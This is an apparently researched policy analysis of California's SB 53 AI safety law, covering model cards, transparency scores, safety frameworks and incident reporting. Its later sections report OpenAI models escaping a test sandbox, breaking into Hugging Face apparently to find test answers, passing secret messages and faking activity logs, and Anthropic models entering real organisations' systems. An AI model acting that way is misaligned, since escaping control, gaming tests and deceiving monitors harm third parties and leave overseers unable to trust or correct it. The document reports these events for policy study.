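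SB 53 does not specify how detailed the risk summaries in a large developer's report must be, or how fully the developer must describe the role of outside evaluators. In June 2025, before the law passed, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry and recommended requiring companies to publish information under clear standards set by policymakers. SB 53 adopted the requirement but left much of the standard to the companies. A developer can therefore mention outside testing without explaining it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little detail about their methods.

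Developers can also redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. JD Supra's *California SB 53* explains that they must describe the nature of each redaction and keep the full text for five years. A visible redaction is better than an omission because readers know the company is withholding something. But the rule also gives developers a reason to write less, since a two-sentence summary of a test leaves nothing to redact.

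The largest companies did not have to change much to comply with California's SB 53. Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, as saying the companies covered were "basically already doing these things". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* concludes that the state AI bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice. The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released a month after SB 53 took effect, was about the company's safety framework rather than a missing card.

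### The Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have measured developers' openness since 2023 with the Foundation Model Transparency Index. It has 100 indicators, each a yes-or-no question such as whether the developer discloses the risks it considered. A developer scores one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. The latest edition is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

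| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents, collected by the researchers |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports that companies prepared for the Index |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Company reports for seven, researchers' own searches for six |

The averages rise and then fall, but they are hard to compare. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and these included previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company, so much of that year's improvement came from the request. In 2025 the researchers replaced the original indicators with a new set of 100, which added topics and required more useful answers on some old ones. As a result, a company that published the same information in both years could have lost points.

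The group of companies also changed. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney entered in 2025 with scores of 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them the average would have been about 49, so the newcomers account for about half of the 17-point drop.

Some of the decline was real, however. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, and Wan and colleagues found other companies that stopped disclosing information they had once published. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, while Anthropic's fell by five, even though the researchers had to compile Anthropic's report themselves.

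The Index measures safety disclosure only roughly. Only ten of the 2025 indicators cover risks and the safeguards built into a model, while 34 cover data, computing power and other inputs, including the water used in training. A developer could double its score without revealing anything more about a model's dangerous abilities. Wan and colleagues found that companies generally published risk evaluations, but often described their methods in too little detail for outsiders to judge or repeat the evaluations.

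### Longer cards, and what readers learn from them

A good test of SB 53 would score the same developers' cards from 2025 and 2026 against one fixed list of indicators, and compare them with cards from developers the law does not cover. Researchers do not seem to have published such a test yet. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) comes closest. It applies 24 of the Index's indicators, unchanged, to 41 models or groups of models. Anyone can download all of these models, and the indicators cover only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

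Islam and Zaman compared each model with its predecessor in 24 cases. The later model scored lower in 11 cases, higher in six and the same in seven. DeepSeek's scores fell from 6 to 5, then 4, then 3. A model could also lose indicators without its total falling. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, from a family of unusually open models, both scored 17, but OLMo 3 gained three indicators and lost three others, including the one for how much computing its final training run used.

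The indicators stayed the same, so a stricter test cannot explain these losses. The losses provide little evidence about SB 53, though, because many of the models came out before 2026 and the indicators do not cover safety testing. Some developers may also have lost indicators only because they did not repeat earlier disclosures, since an indicator counts as lost if the new documents leave out a fact and do not say that the old documents still apply.

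A long model card can describe a model's abilities in detail and its risks only briefly, so its length doesn't show how much it discloses about safety. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that compares the cards of 28 models, lists the one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at 28,000 words. That is probably about ten times as long as Google's six-page card of April 2025. The OpenAI card includes some unflattering results. According to Free Systems' summary, the model left substantial work unfinished in tests of business processes. That result is useful to customers, but it concerns the model's abilities rather than its risks.

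A few details about method can be more useful to someone assessing safety than many pages of description. One developer might spend 2,000 words describing forty tests of whether its model helps with biological weapons, then conclude that the risk is acceptable. Another might write only that novices with the model completed six of ten steps, that novices without it completed five, and that testers had two days and could not retrain the model. The second account is much shorter, but it gives a biologist enough information to disagree with the company.

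*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a close reading of documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, argues that even a candid and detailed card may leave the public with a summary of the company's judgment that readers can only partly trace to the evidence. SB 53 does not address this directly. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* rated the act's transparency provisions as partial because they produce a lot of disclosure but include no check that readers understand it.

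### Do lawyers discourage testing?

Thin cards might also mean that companies avoid finding out about risks, as in theoretical models where disclosure duties discourage testing. The best-known recent allegations of this kind concern Meta's work on virtual reality rather than frontier models. In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a US Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research on harm to children. They and other current and former employees alleged that Meta's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked such studies after an earlier whistleblower leaked internal research in 2021.

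Meta denied this, saying the claims rested on a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in the division concerned since the start of 2022. That figure shows that the research continued, but not how many other studies the lawyers refused or what they removed from the ones they approved.

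If the allegations are true, they are better evidence about the effects of liability than about the effects of ambiguity. Meta had learned from the leak how much internal findings could harm it, and clearer disclosure rules would not have made those findings less useful to a plaintiff. American children's privacy law adds another incentive. A service for general audiences takes on duties when it has actual knowledge that a user is under 13, so a company can avoid a clear duty by not asking users their age.

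The disputes over Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 provide no direct evidence that lawyers cancelled a test or kept a result out of the records. Critics complained only about what Google and OpenAI had published. The Transparency Index could not detect either practice, because a company loses the point whether it never ran a test or hid the result.

Direct evidence would probably have to come from employees, but SB 53's specific whistleblower protections cover only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer on another team who saw a safety test cancelled might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which might not protect them because cancelling a test may not be illegal.

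Legal risk can also encourage companies to keep better records. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, even if the whole industry did less. It cites a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner at fault because the boat lacked a working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but a radio was cheap compared with the cargo. An AI developer that documents its tests can show that it took reasonable care, and Kierans and colleagues think this would reduce its liability. That is plausible for a company whose tests went well, but a record of a warning that managers ignored would help the plaintiff.

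Outside evaluations provide some evidence that frontier developers do not always fear what a test might find. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report and let it publish without their approval. Because these companies agreed to take part, this is weaker evidence about tests a company would rather nobody ran.

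### Competition, trade secrets and haste

The timing of the 2025 cards suggests haste. Legal concerns about the contents of Google's card would have been much the same three weeks later, but an overworked safety team could have finished it by then. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that companies were under more pressure than before to be first, and that safety standards were falling. The pace has since increased for some products. Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash came out three weeks after its predecessor.

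OpenAI decided not to write a card for GPT-4.1, so haste does not explain every missing card. Free Systems lists a card for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a company on a fast schedule can still publish something. But rushed staff may copy much of the previous card, which would satisfy a requirement to publish while telling readers little about the new model.

Trade secrets explain a different set of gaps in disclosure. Wan and colleagues found that companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and how people use their models. Companies may withhold their data sources because of lawsuits, since a list would help authors prove that a company had copied their books. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. But copyright does not explain why companies withhold details of their computing power, which would help a rival estimate how a developer built its model and what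 it cost. Both motives probably affect what companies publish about data, and the scores cannot show how much each one matters.

Customers also seem to affect how much companies disclose. Stanford CRFM reports that the four companies selling mainly to businesses scored about five times as many points for data, computing and other inputs as the other nine. IBM, one of the four, scored 95 overall. Business buyers can ask for information before they sign a contract, and IBM may lose less by sharing it than a company competing to build the most capable model. Wan and colleagues attribute the wide spread in scores mainly to how much each company prioritizes transparency.

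Vague wording makes these causes easier to act on, though none of them depends on it. A company in a hurry can call its release experimental, and one protecting a secret can decide that a short summary is enough. SB 53 has made the first much harder. To prevent the second, California would have to specify which facts about a test a summary must include, such as who ran it, how long they had and what result would have changed the decision to release.

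## Safety frameworks that become binding once published

California lets developers decide how much detail to put in a transparency report, and it gives them almost as much freedom over their safety frameworks. But a large developer must follow the framework it publishes, so it can break the law by missing a target it wasn't legally required to set.

### What the law fixes and what it leaves open

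The act's official text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, responds when a model reaches one, uses outside evaluators and manages risks from using its own models internally. An analysis for legislators, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), notes that the bill sets no particular standards. Developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

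Suppose one developer promises that outside experts will test every new model for at least 200 hours before release, while another writes that it may consult outside experts where appropriate. Both have covered the topic, but if each then gives its testers 150 hours, only the first developer has broken the law.

The act bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about how a company manages it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they have followed their frameworks. The good-faith exception protects a statement only if it was both sincere and reasonable. If a company sincerely calls a model harmless after an hour of testing, a court could still find the statement unreasonable.

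The good-faith exception applies only to statements. In the full text at AGORA, a developer's failure to comply with its own framework is a separate violation with no such exception. A developer that honestly misreads its framework can therefore still face a penalty for violating it.

Developers can change their promises. They must review their frameworks at least once a year, and after a material change they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The act does not prohibit weaker promises or define an adequate justification. If a developer finds on 1 March that its new model needs safeguards it promised but has not built, it could weaken the promise on 2 March, release the model on 3 March and publish the change by 1 April. A court might object that the public could see only the old framework on the day of release, but the developer could avoid that objection by publishing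 the new one first.

According to the committee's analysis, late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exception and removed independent audits that would have started in 2030. The lower penalty gives developers less reason to keep a promise, but it also makes a precise promise less risky to publish. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance of missing a target and, if it does, a 20% chance of paying the maximum penalty. If it publishes the target, it can expect to pay an average of $100,000 in penalties under the old maximum and $10,000 under the new one. If the target would win $50,000 of extra business, the developer will publish it only under the new maximum.

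Both sums are tiny for the companies the law covers, which probably worry more about bad publicity, or about shareholders using a broken promise as evidence that the company misled them. The act does not specify how to count violations, so if a developer goes 90 days without a promised safeguard, a court might count one violation or 90.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI published its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) on 5 February, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The model, which writes software, was the first that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The framework pairs that level with tighter security and with safeguards against misuse by customers and against a misaligned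 model.

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put the misalignment safeguards in place. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied. In the system card, OpenAI had called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it meant to require these safeguards only when a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

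Several passages in the framework bear on which reading is right.

| Passage in the April 2025 framework | Reading it supports |
|---|---|
| The safeguards listed for High cybersecurity include protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no mention of autonomy | The Midas Project's |
| The description of the risk, in the next column, explains that a model could defeat OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI's |
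| The general instructions tell staff to choose safeguards by first working out how the associated risk could arise | OpenAI's |
| A separate table gives a misalignment report as a potential response to long-range autonomy in a model that is High in any area | OpenAI's, weakly, because a High cybersecurity model would otherwise need those safeguards already |
| A list of arguments for showing that a misaligned model is safe includes the model's inability to act autonomously | The Midas Project's, because lack of autonomy is then a way to meet the requirement, not an exemption from it |

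The Midas Project has the better case on the wording alone. The line that imposes the requirement already contains one condition, large-scale internal deployment, so OpenAI could easily have added another. OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the safeguards, but it requires readers to apply a condition from the column that describes the danger. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at Encode, an AI safety advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, wrote on X that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. Outsiders also had some reason to take the text literally, because when OpenAI introduced this version, it described High and Critical, the level above High, as clear thresholds tied to "specific operational commitments".

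SB 53 does not specify who should benefit when a safety framework is unclear. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but a framework is not a contract. The act does tell courts to interpret its own provisions liberally, in line with its purposes. Vague drafting will protect developers if courts give them the benefit of the doubt, but developers will have a reason to write clearly if courts hold them to what a careful outsider would have understood.

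### Was the model autonomous?

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company needed to know whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for this ability and relied on substitute tests. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown the ability in those tests, and that internal experts, including OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

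The other evidence in the card is mixed. OpenAI reported that the model's performance in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government testing centre found that the model kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours, but it solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios set by the outside security company Irregular. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

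OpenAI applied different standards to the two uncertain abilities. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of that ability. If it had applied the cybersecurity standard to both, it would have needed the safeguards even under its own reading of the framework.

OpenAI also admits in the card that it monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report its framework describes. Readers could therefore tell that the monitoring could not stop a misaligned model in the act. The admission is one of the most informative statements in the card, but also one of the most useful to anyone accusing the company in court of breaking the law, so a lawyer reviewing the next card has an obvious reason to remove one like it.

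### What happened next

Nolan reported in February that California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation. Outsiders might therefore hear nothing about an investigation unless it led to a lawsuit or settlement, and developers would not learn how the state interprets an ambiguous framework.

OpenAI promised in the system card to clarify its meaning in future versions of the Preparedness Framework. On 28 May 2026 it published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and named it as its SB 53 framework. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law. A new framework does not cancel an earlier violation, so the Attorney General could still sue over February's release if the older document was OpenAI's legal framework at the time,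 as the Midas Project assumes in its complaint.

The argument restarted in July, after two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The models had apparently operated on their own for days, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026). Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked "where are the safeguards now". OpenAI's defence from February would not cover such models.

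Experts also asked whether the models had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, or devise and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

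The break-in does not clearly meet either description. It involved previously unknown flaws, but the models attacked one company, and Johnston acknowledged that the flaws might not have covered every level of severity. The other description depends on whether Hugging Face was well defended and whether the method was novel. Johnston still thought a plain reading put the models at Critical. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the threshold, but said it was conducting a review and would publish a technical report.

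### Have the frameworks become vaguer?

OpenAI's two documents give the most direct comparison of a framework from before SB 53 with one written to satisfy it.

| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it covers | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
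| Highest cybersecurity threshold | "All severity levels", or novel attacks from a general goal | Almost the same words, with examples added |
| Response at that threshold | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No automatic halt; development may continue if the remaining risk is "acceptable" |
| Misaligned models used internally | Specific safeguards for large-scale use at High cybersecurity | "Appropriate" measures, with provisional risk levels for loss of control |
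| Outside testing | OpenAI will arrange it if it decides a release needs it and testers are available | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| If a rival releases a dangerous model | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, under three conditions | No such clause |

The thresholds in the newer document are at least as specific as the old ones. It covers smaller disasters and gives examples of what a model at each level can do. However, OpenAI's commitments about how it will respond became looser, and the legal framework has no equivalent of the sentence at the centre of the February dispute. The framework also has no escape clause for competition, but OpenAI has less need of one because it promises only "appropriate" measures.

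In its legal framework, OpenAI kept the disputed description of the Critical threshold but left out the firm promise attached to it. If another model approaches that level, experts could again disagree about what "all severity levels" means, but the answer will matter less under that framework.

OpenAI's promises in the Preparedness Framework still have some legal force, because SB 53 bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. But the good-faith exception covers those statements, so OpenAI would have a defence if it sincerely promised to halt development and later changed its mind. It would not have that defence if the promise were in its legal framework. The Attorney General could still argue that the Preparedness Framework counts as a legal framework, since the act defines one by its contents rather than its title.

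Anthropic divided its commitments in the same way five months earlier. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and described its older Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, saying it could go beyond legal requirements or differ from them. This was before anyone accused OpenAI of breaking the law, so the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute cannot be the only reason companies separate legal commitments from voluntary ones.

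We would expect companies that fear being sued over their own promises to write separate documents, but companies also have other reasons to do so. OpenAI's newer framework also serves as the public summary of the framework it must have under the EU's Code of Practice, and a single document for both jurisdictions is easier to maintain. OpenAI's legal staff oversee updates to it, while its safety researchers may want to revise their own policy more freely. Readers now have to compare the two documents to find out which promises OpenAI must keep.

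### Changes that began before the law

All three leading developers had allowed for exceptions in their safety frameworks before Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of the measures in its framework might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

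OpenAI added its own clause that April. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously promised not to release anything above "medium" risk. OpenAI would still have to confirm the rival's release, judge that its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. But it would make most of these judgments itself.

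The same revision moved long-range autonomy from the risks OpenAI tracked most closely to a list of research topics, because OpenAI thought its account of how autonomy could cause severe harm was not mature enough. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz strongly objected that autonomy was "emerging rapidly" and belonged among the main categories. Ten months later, OpenAI was defending itself under a new law by pointing to long-range autonomy, which it still had no robust way to measure. Any ambiguity came from decisions OpenAI made before the legal duty existed.

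Competition explains these exceptions better than SB 53 does. A developer that stops alone loses customers and researchers to rivals that continue. OpenAI also gave practical reasons for its revision, including more frequent releases and the need to plan safeguards for stronger models.

Some of the changes made frameworks broader. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, published a week before Newsom signed the act, added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. A company can therefore cover more dangers while keeping more discretion over how it responds to them.

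Anthropic made the largest change to its safety policy in February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force. The original 2023 policy committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. The new version dropped that unconditional promise and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that stopping while less careful rivals continued could make the world less safe. It also said its thresholds had proved more ambiguous in practice than expected.

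The law is a poor explanation for this change, even though the timing looks like evidence of a chilling effect. Anthropic had already moved its legal commitments into the compliance framework, so it probably did not need to remove the pause from its voluntary policy to avoid a penalty under SB 53. The law better explains why OpenAI and Anthropic each have two documents than why their voluntary promises became weaker.

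States could still push for more precise promises. Ziosi lists the level of detail required in frameworks among the choices California faces as it implements SB 53. A promise of "appropriate" measures may not satisfy New York's requirement to describe practices "in detail". Greater detail would make frameworks easier to check but also give companies more ways to break the law by accident. From 2028, Illinois's auditors will make such breaches harder to overlook.

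### Calling a model dangerous without proof

Anthropic and OpenAI have each put a model in a dangerous category without proof that it belonged there, even though the label triggers promises the company must keep. A company worried about liability should be reluctant to do this.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it applied a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, for the first time. These included tighter security to prevent theft of the model and safeguards against using it to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Unlike with its earlier models, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 was capable enough to require these protections, though it had not established that it was.

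OpenAI took a similar approach to biological risks with its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and to cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex. In November 2025, OpenAI had concluded that an earlier coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, did not reach High in cybersecurity. Readers could therefore see from the label on GPT-5.3-Codex that OpenAI's assessment had changed within three months.

The test results were more informative. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity tests. It completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks, compared with eight for the previous model. OpenAI said that passing all three tests was necessary but not sufficient for a High classification, partly because the simulated networks lacked the active defences of a well-protected target. A security expert could use these details to argue that the classification was too high or too low.

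OpenAI also published results that made its safeguards look weaker. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for ways around one safeguard and found six that worked on every example they tried. The UK AI Security Institute found a general method in about ten hours. OpenAI argued that its other safeguards kept the remaining risk low enough. Customers who knew only that the model had "High" safeguards might have expected them to be harder to defeat.

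Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying on X that this was the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached this level. Many people probably saw only Altman's post, which would have left them more certain about the model's abilities than OpenAI was.

Precautionary labels can also become less informative over time. A company that applies one whenever it cannot rule out a danger may end up applying it to every new model, much as drug companies once reported any event whose link to a drug they could not rule out. OpenAI already treats its GPT-5 models as High in biology as a matter of course, so the label no longer helps readers tell those models apart. But unlike a routine safety report, these labels bring extra safeguards, some of which block legitimate users by mistake,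 so a company has less reason to apply them carelessly.

Anthropic's decision and OpenAI's first one came before SB 53, so the law did not cause them. OpenAI's cybersecurity decision is better evidence against a general chilling effect, because by then the company faced penalties for breaking its own framework. OpenAI may have expected more criticism for missing a danger than for exaggerating one, and a warning that a model is unusually powerful can also attract customers. OpenAI also read the framework as not requiring the misalignment safeguards in this case, which made the label less burdensome.

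Classifying a model as Critical would restrict OpenAI far more, because the company has promised to halt development at that level. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that in early August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that its cyber abilities had reached the critical threshold. OpenAI's legal framework contained no promise to halt, so SB 53 probably did not force the decision. Unless OpenAI had already specified adequate safeguards, the Preparedness Framework calls for more than slowing work, but slowing work is still stronger evidence of caution than a label that doesn't delay the release.

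## AI incident reports and California's plan to widen them

Developers write their own safety frameworks, but California's SB 53 defines the incidents they must report. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and developers report them to the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES).

| Kind of incident | What anyone could check | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their theft or alteration, resulting in death or bodily injury | Whether there was a death or injury | Whether the breach led to it |
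| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true | Whether there were more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage | How much the model contributed |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | Whether there was a death or injury | What counts as losing control |
| A model using deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", outside an evaluation designed to elicit this | Very little | Almost everything |

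In its September 2025 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that amendments meant to satisfy the bill's opponents had limited some of these kinds of incident to events that cause harm. If a foreign intelligence agency copies the weights of a leading model and nobody is hurt, the first kind does not apply, even though the agency can now run the model without its developer's safeguards. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

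The amendment made the duty clearer, because an injury is easier to verify than a danger. It also made the reports less useful. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the government and the public will already know about incidents that kill people or cause massive damage.

Even people who follow the law closely describe it differently. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said at an August 2026 hearing that a loss of control qualified only if it could reasonably be foreseen to lead to 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage. Under the bill's wording, one injury is enough. *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a report by the public broadcaster KQED, describes the law as excluding the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running when its models hacked another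 company. The wording excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and only for the fourth kind of incident. A developer that shared KQED's reading might conclude that it did not have to report anything that happened during a test.

The report can be very short, but it must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer that doubts whether an event qualifies must still explain why it does, which makes precautionary reporting awkward. The FDA avoids this problem by letting drug companies deny that a safety report is an admission.

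An earlier version of the bill had the Attorney General run the reporting system, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the final version, a developer does not have to report directly to the official who can sue it. That may make reporting less intimidating, although the act does not rule out penalties resulting from a report.

### New York and the European Union

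New York and Illinois use California's definition, so their laws have the same gaps. The EU's Code of Practice treats cyberattacks differently.

| | California | New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer report a hack by its model that injures nobody? | Only if it meets every part of the fourth kind | Same as California | Yes, if it is a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | 5 days from learning that the model was involved |
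| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | Report goes to the European AI Office, which must protect confidential information |

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches. It gives developers two days to report disrupted infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They can send a brief first report and add details later.

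Developers still have to judge what counts as "serious" and "indirectly". In September 2025 draft guidance on a separate duty for high-risk AI systems, the European Commission interpreted indirect harm to include a wrong analysis that leads a doctor to harm a patient. But the Code does not require developers to decide whether an event increased the risk of a catastrophe, which is the hardest judgment in the American definition.

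New York's shorter deadline gives a developer less time to make that judgment. A developer with reason to believe that a model hid its actions may still need to investigate for weeks to be sure.

### The OpenAI hack

In mid-2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. KQED reports that the company had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to an isolated environment. The models found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the answers to their test. They had instructions to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later found that about 700 agents, or copies of the models working on tasks, joined the attack, according to Mission Local, the San Francisco news site that published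 Pho's article.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had also contacted law enforcement and other authorities. OpenAI employees told a security conference in August how the agents had worked together (Fortune, 2026).

An OpenAI representative also answered questions from California legislators at a hearing on 10 August, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. He acknowledged that the state had learned of it, and of similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, through voluntary disclosure.

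Nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the first three kinds of incident clearly did not apply, but the fourth is harder to rule out.

| Part of the fourth kind | Reason to think the hack qualified | Reason to think it did not |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | The agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs | Deception may require intent, and the agents may only have been using every available means to finish a task |
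| It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this | OpenAI was testing hacking skill, not deception, and had not planned an attack on a real company | The hack happened during a test, with safeguards deliberately reduced |
| This showed materially increased catastrophic risk | The act's definition of catastrophic risk covers unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade control | The hack caused little financial damage and is a long way from a disaster with 50 victims |

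In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the last part of the definition would be the hardest to satisfy. They also said that public accounts did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR and Redwood's report, published in late August, provided much stronger evidence of deception, but Snow had already told legislators that the hack did not qualify. The new evidence does not prove him wrong, because an incident must meet every part of the definition.

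The law therefore clearly did not require developers to report a harmful loss of control in which nobody was injured. It was unclear whether the agents' deception of OpenAI triggered a reporting requirement, and OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that it did not.

### How candid were the companies?

OpenAI told the public more than the law clearly required, but staying silent would have been risky. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and might have traced it to OpenAI. If it had, people would probably have blamed OpenAI for hiding the attack as well as causing it. OpenAI's announcement is therefore weak evidence that it would disclose an incident nobody else had noticed.

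Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of candour, because the company could probably have avoided or delayed the publicity by not checking its logs. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the hearing that OpenAI's announcement had prompted the company to review about 141,000 of its own test logs. It found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. An outside contractor had left the test connected to the internet, so the models had not broken out of an isolated environment. Anthropic said that it told the organisations and asked an outside group to review the incidents.

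Other facts suggest that voluntary disclosure was incomplete. Mission Local cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity that month, but it limited METR and Redwood's investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to assess the extent of the security failures or how well OpenAI had responded. They could therefore explain far more about what the agents did than about whether OpenAI should have stopped them earlier.

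Even so, Bauer-Kahan thought the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more helpful than what the state would get under SB 53. She may well be right, given how little an SB 53 report has to contain. But a company that volunteers information can choose which questions to answer, and it may attract more scrutiny than one that says nothing. California's Attorney General has announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack. Other developers could conclude from this that voluntarily disclosing an incident is risky.

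### No public count of reports

OES has not published how many incident reports it has received. When Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether any had arrived through the state's online portal, he said that OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic and that the OpenAI hack had not met the threshold, but he did not give a number. The portal's page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, explains what people can submit but has no figures either.

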